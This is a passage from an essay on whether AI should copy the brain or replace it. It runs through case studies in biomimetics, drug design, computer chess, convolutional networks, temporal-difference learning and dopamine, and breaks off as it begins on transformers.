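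He warns that resemblance is poor evidence of copying. Paper cups and rhinoceros horns are both roughly conical, but for different reasons. Cups are conical because cones stack neatly, while horns are conical because they grow by adding material at the base, and a cone can grow this way without changing shape. An engineer who copied the horn's shape because it had evolved would be relying on an advantage that matters only to things that grow.

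Vogel also lists evolution's handicaps. It gets stuck with inferior designs and can hardly ever transfer an invention from one lineage to another. As a result, no animal has metal parts or a wheel and axle large enough to see. Vogel still thinks engineers can learn from biology. Spider silk would make bad parachute cord because it heats up when it stretches, and a thick cord could not lose the heat fast enough, as Zimmer (1998) explains in a review of the book. But Vogel suggests learning how silk's structure produces its properties, then reproducing the useful ones in a material that factories can make cheaply. That would be reverse-engineering, and it requires more knowledge of the original than the replacement argument allows for.

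Vogel's conclusion covers only mechanical devices. His book leaves out biological chemistry, as American Scientist (1998) observed, and chemists routinely modify natural molecules. The diabetes drug semaglutide, for example, is a modified version of the gut hormone GLP-1. Half of the natural hormone disappears from the blood in about two minutes, but half of a dose of semaglutide remains after a week. As with lispro, the chemists kept the hormone's effect and changed how long it lasts. Someone who applied Vogel's conclusion to drugs would have expected both projects to fail.

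It is unclear whether the history of insulin or that of heart pumps is the better guide, because a brain is neither a single molecule nor a mechanical device. The same review noted that people had barely begun to compare biological and human-designed ways of computing.

### Trying to measure the difference

Individual examples can easily be picked to suit an argument, so several people have tried to compare natural and human designs more systematically. Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, used TRIZ, a Russian method that sorts inventions by the principle that solves the problem. They found only a 12% similarity between the principles used in biology and those used in technology. In their data, according to *Organismal Design and Biomimetics*, technology relied on energy 60% of the time and biology 5% of the time. These results support Vogel's view that engineers usually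 do something different from nature. They do not show that the engineers' way is better, because Vincent and colleagues compared types of solution, not how well they worked.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano informally estimated how the performance of human-made devices compares with that of their natural counterparts, for a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra on when AI would match humans. The devices typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass to do the same job. Artificial hearts were 10 to 100 times worse than real ones by this measure, although solar panels converted light slightly more efficiently than plants. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra used comparisons like these when she assumed that AI would need ten times as many operations a second as the brain, which she estimated to perform about 10¹⁵.

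The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use computation too differently for one to predict the other. He pointed out that nobody expects human-level AI to need 20 watts just because the brain runs on about that much. Even Christiano's few examples varied widely, so there is also little reason to expect the gap to be similar for kidneys, eyes and minds. Heart pumps suggest a further problem, since patients needed a pump that would keep working for years, and one that used 50 times as much power as a heart could still save their lives.

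The choice of examples can reverse the result. AI Impacts (2020) compared animals and aircraft by how far they could carry a given weight on a given amount of energy. The wandering albatross originally came first. In 2022, AI Impacts added one solar-powered aircraft, the Airbus Zephyr S, which scored about 50 times as high as the albatross. When weight was ignored and only distance on a given amount of energy counted, the monarch butterfly was still more than 200 times better than the Zephyr. AI Impacts had chosen its examples informally and called the result weak evidence. It had also planned a broader comparison covering about thirty problems, including pumping blood, but its page on that project has no results.

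People's memories are an even worse sample. Flapping aircraft make a good story because they failed in public, while few people outside medicine know that lispro is insulin with two amino acids swapped. Lists of artificial organs also leave out the organs that no machine can permanently replace, such as the liver, which performs hundreds of chemical tasks. Both biases make replacement look more successful than it has been. But failed edits also go unnoticed, since a drug company has little reason to advertise the molecules it abandoned.

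### When to edit and when to replace

Lilly's chemists could make natural insulin in bacteria, so they could test an edit just by changing the gene. They knew which surfaces made insulin molecules stick together, and could alter one without weakening insulin's binding to its receptor. They also had good reason to stay close to the original, because insulin works only if it fits that receptor, and they could not redesign the receptor in a patient's cells.

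The designers of heart pumps could not make living heart muscle. Muscle can only push by contracting, so a heart has to beat, and it repairs itself as it works. Metal and plastic pumps that imitated the beat could not repair themselves, and they wore out. A rotor suited metal and plastic much better. The designers could also state the pump's main task in litres per minute and measure it directly.

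Editing was therefore better when engineers could reproduce the original, knew which part caused the problem, and needed the result to fit into a system they couldn't change. Replacement was better when they had to work in a different material and could define the main function separately from the biology. This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on two cases.

An emulated brain would meet only some of the conditions for editing. Its operators could copy it exactly, but they would often not know which part to change, as with working memory. They would also have less need to fit the result into an existing body, so they would be freer to start from scratch.

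## Computer chess

From the 1950s to the 1970s, many programmers tried to make chess programs choose moves the way a master does. The programs that eventually beat the best human players worked differently, although one of the most recent resembles a master more than earlier ones did.

### Searching everything or only the promising moves

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) explained why no machine could play chess by calculating every possible game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly 1,000 positions. If each side makes 40 moves, there are about 1,000⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰ possible games. A machine that checked a million of these every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

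A program must therefore stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon suggested a formula along these lines:

f = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) + 0.1(M − M′) + …

The letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns and available moves, and the primed letters count Black's. The program assumes that its opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, and chooses the move with the highest score after that reply. If White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave them worth +1, −7 and −6, White chooses the move worth +1.

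Shannon described two strategies for deciding which positions to score. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes even at a million a second. A type B program examines only promising moves, follows them further, and stops only where no exchange of pieces is under way. It needs a rule for choosing those moves, and Shannon proposed giving priority to checks, captures and attacks.

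Type B is closer to how people play. Shannon cited a study in which a master, thinking aloud, considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. He expected type B to work better, but he did not want programmers to design the strategy "in our own image". Computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns, so he thought they should calculate far more than people do.

### How chess masters think

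The study Shannon cited was by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who wanted to know what masters do that weaker players don't. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), he found no large difference in how many moves the two groups considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters thought of better moves to consider, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones.

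De Groot did find a large difference in memory. After looking at a position for five seconds, masters could put almost every piece back in the right place. Chase and Simon repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. They used middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces. Some of these positions came from the middle of an exchange, and the master complained that they made no sense, so Chase and Simon also tried nine calmer positions.

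| Player | Pieces placed correctly, first set | Share correct, calmer positions |
|---|---|---|
| Master | about 16 | 81% |
| Good amateur | about 8 | 49% |
| Beginner | about 4 | 33% |

They then shuffled the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. The experiment had only one player at each level, so it could have missed a small difference. The Psychonomic Society reports that later research found a small advantage for experts on random boards.

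Chase and Simon concluded that masters have the same limited short-term memory as everyone else but see the board in larger chunks. Someone who has room for about five chunks but remembers 20 pieces must be storing four or five pieces in each. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns. In Chase and Simon's view, years of practice turn slow reasoning into fast recognition, which brings good moves to mind. Masters therefore became much better thinkers, at least about chess, without the larger working memory that people propose giving emulated brains.

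This finding was a problem for anyone writing a type B program. Programmers can easily make a program consider few moves, but masters can safely ignore most moves only because they recognise the good ones, and they can't fully explain how they do it.

### Programs that imitated masters

Herbert Simon had worked on such a program with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s. Dr. Dobb's describes it as the first program that aimed to imitate the play of grandmasters. It had a list of goals, such as keeping its pieces safe and controlling the centre, and a separate routine to suggest moves for each goal. It then played the first move that seemed good enough. It played weakly. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took almost forty.

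Mikhail Botvinnik was better placed to copy a master's thinking, since he was an electrical engineer and had been world champion for most of 1948 to 1963. His program, Pioneer, was supposed to search very few lines but follow them a long way. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Pioneer*, the program would pick a target, such as an enemy piece, and trace the paths along which its own pieces could reach it. Pioneer would add the paths the opponent could use to interfere and the paths its own pieces could use to respond, and would discard any line in which a piece could not arrive in time.

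Botvinnik's team worked on Pioneer through the 1970s and 1980s. He published the program's analysis of selected positions, but according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Mikhail Botvinnik*, it never played a complete game in public.

The journalist Frederic Friedel (2020) describes visiting Botvinnik's team in 1982 with Ken Thompson, whose chess machine Belle was then the computer champion. The team could not show them the program, but explained convincingly how it would find a famous bishop sacrifice that Botvinnik had played in 1938. Thompson then asked about a 1913 game that Alexander Alekhine, a later world champion, had won by sacrificing his queen. Friedel had removed one white pawn, which made the sacrifice a mistake that lost the game. Botvinnik saw this and stopped smiling. His team worked through the position on paper and announced that their program would definitely find the sacrifice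 in under two minutes.

Friedel concluded that the team had mainly been adjusting its method to find the one famous move. He was a friend of both Thompson and Botvinnik, and his story, told almost forty years later, may have been embellished over time. The program also never played a full game, so we can't tell how well its method would have worked. But the story illustrates the difficulty well, because Botvinnik could see at a glance what his written rules did not capture.

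### Why the Northwestern team gave up selective search

The strongest program of the early 1970s was Chess, written mainly by David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University. Until 1973 it was a type B program, meaning it gave each move a quick score, kept the best few and ignored the rest. It won the North American computer championship three years in a row, though Slate and Atkin thought it played at the level of a weak club player and expected its luck to run out.

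They had become deeply dissatisfied with the routine that picked the plausible moves. In 1973 they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which means examining every legal move, according to their recollection quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*. The new version won that year's championship within months, with little testing, and a later one won the world computer championship in 1977.

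Selective search is risky because the program has to reject moves before examining their consequences. Shannon warned that a move that appears to give away a piece is often very strong. Suppose the selection routine keeps the best move 95% of the time. Over a game of 40 moves, it has about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of never discarding the best move. Many of these omissions would do little harm, but a single bad one can lose the game.

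Full-width search also took less computation than Shannon's estimate suggested, because of a method called alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, it can skip the other replies to that move without changing the answer. With 30 legal moves at each turn and three moves by each side, there are 30⁶ = 729 million final positions. In the best case, alpha-beta needs to score only 30³ + 30³ − 1 = 53,999 of them.

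The search is fastest when the program examines the best moves first, so it still needs some way to estimate which moves are promising. But a mistake in this estimate only slows the search, whereas in a type B program it could make the program miss the best move altogether.

Slate and Atkin rewrote the whole program when they changed strategy, so the new version's success is not a clean comparison of the two strategies. The old code was so disorganised that they had trouble finding the part that evaluated positions. But other results also favoured searching every move. In 1980 Belle, which did this on special hardware, easily won a playoff for the world computer championship against Chaos, one of the few selective programs left. Later programmers brought back some selectivity by searching unpromising moves less deeply, but by then they could test each shortcut against a program that already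 played well.

### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. At its peak it evaluated about 200 million positions a second. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, points out that it also contained a great deal of human knowledge. It judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. One feature applied to a rook behind a pawn of its own colour. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might leave the file, the rook got about half the credit it would get for an open file. Deep Blue's designers say this feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

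They had therefore borrowed much of what masters know about chess, but not the way masters choose moves.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules. It has a neural network that it trained by playing against itself.

1. The network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability p of being worth playing. It also predicts the result of the game, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
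2. A search follows the moves that the network rates highly, spending more time on those that continue to look good.
3. The program plays a move that the search favoured and repeats the process until the game ends.
4. Training then adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where z is the actual result and π is the share of the search that each move received. The first part makes the network better at predicting who will win. The second makes it favour at first sight the moves that it previously found only by searching.

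David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading conventional program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish. Over three minutes of thought, the machines compare with de Groot's master roughly as follows:

| Player | Positions considered for one move | Where its judgement came from |
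|---|---|---|
| De Groot's master | 44 | Years of study and play |
| AlphaZero | about 11 million | Games against itself |
| Deep Blue | about 36 billion | About 8,000 features, many based on expert analysis |

AlphaZero is in effect a type B program with a good rule for choosing promising moves. Chase and Simon thought that chess masters recognise at a glance what deserves attention, and AlphaZero's network does something similar. But nobody copied this judgement from an expert, and Vogel warned that resemblance is poor evidence of copying. AlphaZero also examines far more positions than a person does, and it learned from about 44 million games, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day.

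Psychologists had accurately described the right combination, a narrow search guided by learned recognition, more than forty years before AlphaZero. But programmers could not produce the recognition from that description. They also needed a learning method and enough computing power. This supports the third premise of the replacement argument, that engineers need to know little about how the biological design works.

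Someone who favours copying the brain can fairly reply that chess programmers never had access to one, only to players' remarks and the results of memory tests. An emulation of a grandmaster would include the 50,000 patterns without anyone writing them down, and an engineer might then connect its judgement to a fast search. But a person takes seconds to judge a position, so even an emulation running a thousand times faster would be much slower than AlphaZero's network. Chess is thus strong evidence against copying what experts say about their thinking, but much weaker evidence against copying the brain.

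### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) treats chess as one example of a general pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a breakthrough comes from a more general method that can use much more computation. Sutton thinks search and learning are the most important of these methods, and that they win because computation keeps getting cheaper. He finds the same pattern in the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Language models are a further example.

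Nielsen objects that Deep Blue doesn't fit the pattern well, since it combined massive search with thousands of hand-made features. He also complains that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately" without saying when. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program like AlphaZero running on 1997 hardware. If so, IBM's engineers were right to use expert knowledge, even though AlphaZero later did without it.

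Other objections concern which problems Sutton's lesson applies to. Nobody trains a neural network to replace a pocket calculator, and Nielsen notes that better algorithms have sped up the factoring of large numbers more than faster hardware has. He quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning unless researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the lesson applies best where human knowledge is weak or hard to state mathematically. Much of a chess master's knowledge fits that description, unlike a symmetry or Bayes' rule.

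AlphaZero's training also relied on the rules of chess to determine who had won. A program can play millions of games and get a reliable result after each one. The same method can't teach a program which scientific questions are worth studying, because nobody can score its answers as quickly or easily.

Sutton's lesson fits the history of chess well as a claim about the long run, but an engineer cannot use it to predict what will work best this year. It also does not rule out learning from the brain. Sutton opposes building in the contents of human minds, such as our ideas about space or objects, because he thinks their complexity is endless. He wants AI that "can discover like we can", so a researcher who took a learning method from the brain would be following his advice.

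### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If AlphaZero's judgement didn't come from people, it might include ideas that people have never had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; final version in *PNAS*, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They began with positions in which AlphaZero had considered two plans and preferred one. Each position along a plan produces a pattern of activity in the network, which is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues searched for a set of weights, v, that gave the preferred plan a higher score than the rejected one at each step:

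v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Many sets of weights v satisfy this condition, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to involve only a few parts of the network. They treated each v chosen this way as a possible concept.

Most of these candidate concepts were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two tests. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether it was new, they compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games could explain it, and kept the concepts that the human patterns explained less well.

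Four top grandmasters then took part in an experiment. They solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied those puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero preferred, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

The experiment tested only four grandmasters, and some of their gain may have come from getting used to this type of puzzle. It also did not test whether they went on to win more games. It is still good evidence that people can extract something useful from a mind that nobody designed in detail.

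Schut and colleagues could read every number in AlphaZero's network, as the operators of an emulated brain could read the state of every simulated synapse. But to learn what AlphaZero knew, they had to invent a way to find its concepts and test them on another copy. Their method produced example positions instead of explanations in words, so the grandmasters had to work out the ideas for themselves. The operators of an emulation could run similar tests on copies of it, but a brain is far larger than AlphaZero's network, and few of its abilities can be tested with puzzles that have a known best answer.

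## Convolutional networks and the dopamine signal

Neuroscientists had been recording from single cells in the visual cortex since the 1950s, so researchers who wanted machines to see had more to work with than chess programmers did. The vision programs they built are probably the most popular example of AI learning from the brain. Reward learning is the other favourite example, though its algorithm came before the brain recordings that made it famous.

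### Simple and complex cells

In 1958, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were showing spots to a cat while listening over a loudspeaker to one cell in its visual cortex. After several hours, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel recalls in a passage quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. The cell was responding to the thin shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot.

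Hubel and Wiesel went on to describe two kinds of cell. A simple cell responds best to an edge at one angle in one place. A complex cell also responds best to one angle, but the edge can fall anywhere within a larger area. According to *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model*, they suggested that each simple cell receives signals from several earlier cells whose fields of view lie along a line. A complex cell could combine signals from simple cells that respond best to the same angle in neighbouring places.

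### Fukushima's neocognitron

In *Neocognitron*, the Japanese engineer Fukushima (1980) turned this scheme into a program. He hoped that a network able to recognise patterns as people do would help explain the brain. His earlier network, the cognitron, had treated the same shape in two places as two different shapes.

The neocognitron alternates between layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, and layers of C-cells, modelled on complex ones. All the S-cells in one group look for the same feature in different parts of the image. Leaving out the inhibition that Fukushima also included, the output of the S-cell at position n is

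S(n) = max(0, Σ w(v) · x(n + v))

Here x is the brightness of each pixel, v runs over a small patch, and w is a set of weights that the whole group shares. Engineers call w a filter, and applying it at every position is a convolution. Each C-cell responds if any of several neighbouring S-cells does, which is a form of pooling.

Suppose a row of pixels reads 0 0 0 1 1 1, with an edge in the middle. The filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from the one on its right, giving 0 0 1 0 0. If the edge moves one place to the right, the filter gives 0 0 0 1 0. A pooling cell that takes the largest value gives 1 both times, despite the small shift. Later layers filter and pool the outputs of earlier ones, which lets them detect combinations of edges and eventually whole characters.

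Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real neurons keep their connections matched like this. Experiments on fish and amphibians encouraged him. In these, nerve fibres from the eye grew back in an orderly pattern even after surgeons had removed half of the brain area they connect to. Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* quotes him as saying that the experiments gave him the idea of keeping the connections matched.

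The evidence from the visual cortex was less encouraging. Gershman (2024) points out in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* that Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells differed in shape, and that their fields of view ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Convolutional networks use exact copies of the same unit instead, which turned out to be very useful because a network that shares its weights has far fewer to learn.

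### A different way of learning

The neocognitron learned from unlabelled images by strengthening the connections of whichever cells responded most. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept the alternating layers but trained them by backpropagation. This method compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight affected the error, and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error.

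Their network read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Its first layer had four filters, each with 26 weights, and applied each filter at 576 positions. Using the same weights at every position reduced the number of weights in that layer from 4 × 576 × 26 = 59,904 to 104. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent parameters, few enough to learn from 9,840 example digits. It misread 3.4% of the test digits.

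| Feature | In the visual cortex | In Le Cun's network |
|---|---|---|
| Each detector sees a small patch | Yes | Yes |
| Later cells pool neighbouring detectors | Yes, in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme | Yes |
| Detectors in different places are exact copies | No | Yes |
| Learning method | Unknown | Backpropagation |

Backpropagation owed little to measurements of the brain. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, say that backpropagation and most later improvements in training came from the mathematics of optimisation. Many scientists long thought that a real brain could not use backpropagation. However, some of the people who first saw its importance were psychologists and neuroscientists who wanted to explain human thought, so brain research supplied some of the motive for the work.

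These networks became dominant in 2012, when *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning program had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled images in under a week, on two graphics processors.

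Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran ablation tests, removing parts of the program to see how much each contributed. Removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the program perform worse, although each held at most 1% of the parameters. This supports the idea of a deep hierarchy that neuroscientists had proposed. Another part, which imitated the way active neurons suppress their neighbours, lowered the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. Two years later, Simonyan and Zisserman found that the same feature did not help their deeper networks.

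In MIT's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, the neuroscientist James DiCarlo takes the 2012 result as proof that copying the brain's methods is the best way to advance AI. Krizhevsky and colleagues give a different account, in which neuroscientists had proposed the hierarchy without knowing how a network could learn it, and the networks of the 1980s had then needed much more data and computing power.

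### Would engineers have found convolution anyway?

Engineers had good reasons to use convolution that didn't depend on research on cats' vision. Le Cun and colleagues argued that a detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in others. They credited weight sharing to a 1986 paper on backpropagation and said only that their design was "reminiscent" of the neocognitron. Engineers had been sliding small edge-detecting filters over digital images since the 1960s. In the late 1980s, Alex Waibel and colleagues shared weights across time in a speech recognition network for the same reason, since a sound is the same whenever it occurs.

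Engineers would probably have found convolution without the brain as an example, though perhaps some years later. It is less certain that they would have stacked many convolutional layers and trusted the network to learn all of them. Most vision researchers believed that people had to design vision systems by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper from LeCun's group because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The researchers who persisted with neural networks came from a tradition that took the brain seriously. Without that example, fewer of them might have kept working through the decades when neural networks performed poorly.

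Later work gives a rough idea of how much the borrowed structure helped. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images. Its vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and lets every patch influence every other from the first layer. This design drops the features that came from the cortex, namely pooling and most of the restriction to small neighbourhoods. It still applies exactly the same weights to every patch, which the cortex does not do.

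Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of the same size, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023). After training on much larger collections, one with 300 million images, they matched or beat the best existing programs. OpenAI's image-GPT went further and dropped almost every built-in assumption about images. *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021) attributes its success to its great size, which let it learn the relationships that weren't built in.

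The structure from the visual cortex thus substituted for data. This mattered a great deal in 2012, when nobody could have trained a network on 300 million labelled photographs, but much less by 2020. If engineers had never heard of Hubel and Wiesel or thought of convolution themselves, they might have reached the same accuracy about eight years later by using more data. That is a guess, because the success of 2012 also attracted much of the money and talent that made the later work possible.

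### More accurate networks, worse models of the brain

Convolutional networks were useful to neuroscientists too. Around 2013, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognise objects could predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. The more accurately a network recognised objects, the better it predicted this activity. This suggested that engineers who improved machine vision would gradually rediscover how the brain sees.

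In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues checked whether that was still true. They took recordings of neurons in two monkeys viewing images and showed the same images to 135 networks. For each network, they fitted a formula that predicted the neurons' activity from the network's, then tested it on an image left out of the fitting. The networks best at recognising objects were now worse at predicting the neurons' activity.

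In a later review, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Networks at that level explained about half the variation in the neurons' activity, and more accurate ones explained less. Of the hundreds of networks they tested, 111 were as accurate as people and 4 were more accurate.

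To find out what had changed, Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks often relied on other parts, such as the background or a watermark. The researchers then trained some networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts from people. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons better and were still good at recognising objects.

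The decline only weakly supports the replacement argument. A program that recognises a fish by the photographer's watermark will score well on ImageNet without being any better at vision. The success of the extra penalty also shows that a network can be accurate without becoming less like a brain. The 2023 experiment used few neurons and only 14 images per monkey, although the same pattern appeared in other recordings.

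### The temporal-difference error

An animal that gets a reward has to work out which of the things that happened earlier predicted it. In the 1980s, Rich Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Andrew Barto developed a method for this called temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward is still to come. At each step it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

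Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ to V(now), where α sets how fast it learns. This lets it learn from a change in its own predictions, without waiting for the reward.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time, then a tone sounds, then juice worth 1 arrives. Let γ be 1 and α be one half, and let all the predictions start at 0. On the first trial, nothing is surprising until the juice, which produces an error of 1 and raises the prediction at the tone to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5. That is an error too, so the light's prediction rises to 0.25. The error gradually moves back to the earliest event that predicts the juice:

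| Trial | Error at light | Error at tone | Error at juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz had recorded almost exactly this pattern in monkeys. Certain neurons that release dopamine fired when a monkey got unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, they fired less than usual when it was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine signals the temporal-difference error. Many researchers had thought that it signalled pleasure, but that would not explain why the neurons stopped responding to the juice.

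### Did the algorithm come from animals?

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, count temporal-difference learning among the AI methods influenced by brain science, in which they include psychology. They cite experiments in which an animal learns to value one signal only because it predicts another, as the light predicts the tone in the example.

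Gershman replies that Sutton and Barto had largely the same animal data in 1981, when they first wrote about conditioning, as in 1990, when they explained it with the new algorithm. If the data had been enough to suggest the method, they could have found it in 1981. In between, they worked out the general problem a learner must solve. The dopamine evidence came after 1990.

Psychology probably contributed more than Gershman's account implies, because Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had already proposed in 1972 that animals learn from the difference between expected and actual reward. But engineers had published essentially the same rule in 1960, for training electronic circuits. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 adjusted its evaluation of a position towards those of later positions, which is the main idea of temporal-difference learning. Samuel was building on Shannon's work on chess,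 so people would very likely have had this idea without any experiments on animals.

Distributional reinforcement learning followed the same order of events. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind found that a program played video games better if it learned the whole range of possible rewards and not only the average. One way to learn the range is to use several predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an ordinary predictor settles at 5. A predictor that reacts three times as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones settles at 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5.

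Will Dabney and colleagues then looked for such differences in recordings from mice, and in 2020 reported finding them. The same reward made some dopamine neurons fire more than usual and others less, as if each were predicting a different amount of reward. Neuroscientists had already seen that these neurons varied, but had no strong reason to think the variation was useful before AI researchers suggested one.

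Gershman thinks researchers studying any kind of brain data have to know what kind of structure they are looking for, much as Orville Wright said of watching birds. The operators of an emulated brain would have to know this too.

The dopamine system is one of the few parts of an emulated brain for which an engineer would have both an equation and the cells that appear to carry it out. Drugs suggest that increasing the dopamine signal to make the emulation learn faster could be dangerous. Cocaine raises dopamine levels directly, and the neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that this acts as a positive error that no prediction can cancel. The brain would then keep raising the value of whatever leads to the drug, however often the person takes it. Dopamine is also necessary for normal movement, so changing it throughout the brain would affect movement as well as learning.

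### How much does AI owe to neuroscience?

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues call neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI and ask for much more investment in combining the two fields. The 27 authors include LeCun and Surya Ganguli. In Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), Ganguli listed many ideas that AI took from the study of biological intelligence, including convolution, pooling and temporal-difference learning.

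Such lists are hard to assess because an idea can have more than one origin. Ganguli and Hassabis et al. both trace dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, to the randomness of real neurons. Krizhevsky et al. justify it as a way to average many networks with little computation. Both accounts may be true, but only the second explains why dropout works.

Gershman accepts that the brain loosely inspired AI but thinks ideas have mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience. He suggests looking for convergence instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is a good sign that it is worth developing. Hassabis and colleagues recommend the same approach, which they call validation. Although they advocate learning from neuroscience, they say AI designers need the brain's algorithms and general organisation, not its exact circuits,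 and that biological plausibility is "a guide, not a strict requirement". They disagree with Gershman mostly about how often new ideas will come from the brain.

Zador and colleagues concede that the neuroscience findings AI has used are often decades old. Their case for drawing more on neuroscience rests mainly on what animals could still do better than AI in 2023, such as navigating unfamiliar surroundings. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as a real one does. In 2018, Ganguli doubted that networks starting from random weights would lead to more general, human-like intelligence. AI developers have since made a great deal of progress with that approach, which is a reason to be cautious about similar predictions for physical skills.

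Energy use is a better argument for studying the brain. By Zador and colleagues' figures, training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. Developers can, however, copy a trained model as often as they like. Gershman agrees that biology could be a useful guide to saving energy. When Harvard set up an institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence, he told its directors that if they wanted brain-inspired AI, they should limit their computers to the power of a light bulb. They did not take his advice. Researchers have little need to find out how the brain uses so little energy as long as they can buy more electricity.

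## Large language models

Large language models are the biggest test of the replacement argument so far. They do much of the intellectual work that once required a person, and their designers took little from neuroscience. But they are a less clean example than the aeroplane, because they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They also need far more data than a child does, and some researchers think the best way to learn how to close that gap is to study the brain.

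### From machine translation to the transformer

Almost all of today's leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) to translate English into German and French. Earlier translation networks compressed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at the original words as it wrote and give more weight to the relevant ones. They called this attention. Vaswani and colleagues found that they could keep attention and drop most of the rest of the older design.

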